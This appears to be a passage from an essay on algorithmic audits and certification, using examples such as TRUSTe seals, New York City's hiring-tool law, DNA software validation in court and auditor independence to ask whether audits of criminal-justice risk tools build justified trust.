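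A seal could be a bad sign even when the certifying company had checked the site. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against independent tests for problems such as spam and malicious downloads. The tests classed 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites in general. Well-known, respectable companies had little need for a seal, but dubious ones had a strong reason to buy one, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to exclude them. A rival scheme with stricter requirements did better.

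Edelman's tests measured more than the privacy practices that TRUSTe certified, so some of those sites may have met its standard. But few visitors would have known exactly what the seal covered. The same could happen with risk tools. A vendor that journalists have accused of bias has more reason than its rivals to buy a certificate. If the standard is easy to meet, a prison service will learn almost nothing from the certificate.

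Edwards and Veale cited this kind of record as a reason to doubt that voluntary certification would work. A law requiring audits would at least stop the worst vendors from avoiding them, if it were enforced.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, provides a test outside criminal justice of whether audits build trust. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

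The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 21% of black applicants and 30% of white applicants, and white applicants have the highest selection rate, the ratio for black applicants is 21/30, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. The law also does not require the auditor to check whether the people selected perform well in the job.

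Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can say that its managers treat the score as one consideration among many. Most courts could say the same about their risk scores, so a similar law for criminal justice might not cover those courts.

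For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may have used no hiring algorithm or decided that theirs was exempt. The researchers chose the title because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law.

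The New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her has no reason to complain, and most defendants would have the same difficulty.

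### Compliance as proof in court

Audit washing is the use of a weak audit to make an inadequate system seem trustworthy. It can be especially harmful in criminal court, where a judge may treat compliance with a standard as evidence that software is reliable.

American federal judges apply the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, before they let a jury hear scientific evidence. They consider whether scientists have tested and generally accept the method, how often it errs, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether standards govern its use. On the standards factor, the government showed in *U.S. v. Anderson* that a DNA program complied with a scientific working group's guidelines and with the American standard for such software. The court concluded that "this factor weighs in favor of admissibility" (quoted in Jin and colleagues).

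The court was deciding what the test required it to decide, and compliance was one factor among several. But compliance is stronger evidence of reliability when fewer unreliable programs would also comply. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a program is reliable for a certain kind of sample, and that 95% of reliable programs would meet the standard. If 90% of unreliable programs would meet it too, learning that this one complies should raise her estimate only to 81%. If just 20% of them would, her estimate should rise to 95%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for the DNA standard. The five test reports that Jin and colleagues examined suggest that the standard is easy to meet.

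Only the Maryland State Police claimed in its report to have complied with that standard. It found that up to 1.3% of results wrongly implicated a non-contributor and up to 16% wrongly excluded a real contributor. The laboratory reported that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not said beforehand what error rates it would accept. Reports from Colorado and New York City were copyrighted by the software's developer, which suggests that the developer had done at least some of the testing. A judge who heard only that these laboratories had validated the software would probably assume that their own analysts had done the testing.

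Judges can go beyond checking compliance and examine the laboratory's own tests, as they did in *Ortiz* and *Johnston*. A defence lawyer can encourage this by asking what test result would have counted as a failure for the software.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade this part of an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. People who review their own work get 0, and a second team in the same organisation gets 1. A separate firm that the organisation pays gets 2, and they say most third-party audits of algorithms today are of this kind. An auditor gets 3 only if someone outside the organisation appoints and pays it and it has an enforceable right of access.

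*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by contrast, accepts that clients may pay their auditors if there are strict safeguards, as in financial auditing. It discusses several, including legal liability for false assurance and a ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed the need for that ban. In the previous year, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

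The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 of these factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In one group, the factories continued to choose and pay their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other people repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate work.

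Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Their more honest audits also led factories to pollute less, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

This approach would suit some audits of risk tools better than others. A second auditor can recalculate a sample of scores, as someone could have done with OxRec, and quickly catch an auditor who approved wrong ones. An auditor's opinion that a tool is "fair" is much harder to check. A justice ministry that buys a tool would also be a poor choice to run the central fund, since it wants the tool to pass.

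Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. They don't yet recommend any of these options because there is so little evidence about them. Insurers would be less useful in criminal justice, because wrongly detained people often cannot get compensation, and a tool that leads to no claims costs an insurer nothing.

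### Accreditation and the auditors' auditors

An accreditation body checks whether auditors or laboratories are competent, and it can withdraw its approval. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, accepts that certifiers may come to serve the industry. It therefore proposes that others oversee them and regularly check whether different certifiers reach consistent results. One way to check would be to send several certifiers the same tool with a known error planted in it.

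Financial auditing provides some evidence that auditors do better work when outsiders can inspect them. After Enron, Congress created a board, the PCAOB, to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

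Inspection also seems to affect trust. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once the board had begun inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors gave the figures more weight. Together, the two studies come close to what O'Neill asked for, since trust rose where there was some reason to think that audits had improved. But the result may not apply to defendants, because investors read accounts as part of their job and most defendants have never seen a validation report.

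Inspection and accreditation still miss serious failures. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its balance sheet turned out not to exist. A leading audit firm had approved its accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues conclude that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The accounting scholar Michael Power also described a "regress of mistrust", in which people who can't trust an organisation must trust its auditor, and then whoever inspects the auditor. O'Neill doesn't think anyone can escape this completely, because no guarantee is complete.

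### Published reports and repeat audits

Publishing audit results puts pressure on organisations that care about their reputation. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three named companies' software for classifying people's sex from photographs, and published the error rates. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from two companies that the first audit had not named misclassified 31% and 23% of these women.

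This was not a randomised experiment, so the named companies might have improved anyway. They also had customers who could leave, unlike a prison service. Still, it is better evidence than there is for most of these remedies. American DNA laboratories have been slow to follow the example. The five reports that Jin and colleagues examined were the only ones on STRmix in the national public repository.

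An audit also goes out of date when someone changes the software. New York City's DNA laboratory developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that a state commission approved in 2010. The laboratory began using it in 2011, ran into a problem and rewrote part of the code, which made the program ignore some of the DNA data in some cases. The laboratory apparently didn't seek new approval, so people continued to rely on the approval of a version no longer in use.

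Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. For a risk tool, this could mean a new version of the code, a new questionnaire or a different group of people to score. There is little direct evidence on whether repeat audits work. Requiring them does not ensure that they happen, as TRUSTe's missing checks show. Three of the five DNA reports were older than the 2020 standard. The standard advises laboratories to review old tests, but none of the laboratories behind these three reports had added an updated report to the repository. If each certificate named the exact version tested and each report to a court named the version used, a lawyer could spot a mismatch without technical knowledge.

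### Defence experts and the power to suspend

In 2016 a federal judge ordered the New York laboratory to hand over its program's source code. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert who later co-wrote the study with Jin, found the change, a function that ignored data. The laboratory, which was already moving to STRmix, defended the program's accuracy. Its own staff had written the change and the state had approved the program, but nobody outside the laboratory seems to have known about the change until Adams read the code.

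These cases are good evidence that access can reveal what official reviewers missed, but they are few and were well resourced. The public defenders interviewed for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* said it was hard to find experts and to learn how laboratories used the software. A right of access will therefore help few defendants unless the state also pays for experts. Letting defendants use one expert's findings in every case that involved the same version of the software would cost less, but protective orders often prevent this.

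Someone must also be able to stop the use of a faulty tool. In 2021 prosecutors in Washington, D.C., hired outside experts to review firearms evidence from the city's accredited crime laboratory. The experts reported serious errors, and the accreditation body suspended and then withdrew the laboratory's accreditation. Accreditation had not prevented the errors, but withdrawing it stopped the testing immediately because the laboratory could not operate without it. The city sent work elsewhere.

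No comparable licence exists for most risk scores. Any authority that relies on a risk tool should have a fallback ready before it starts, or it will be tempted to keep using scores it knows are wrong. The Dutch probation service had no such fallback.
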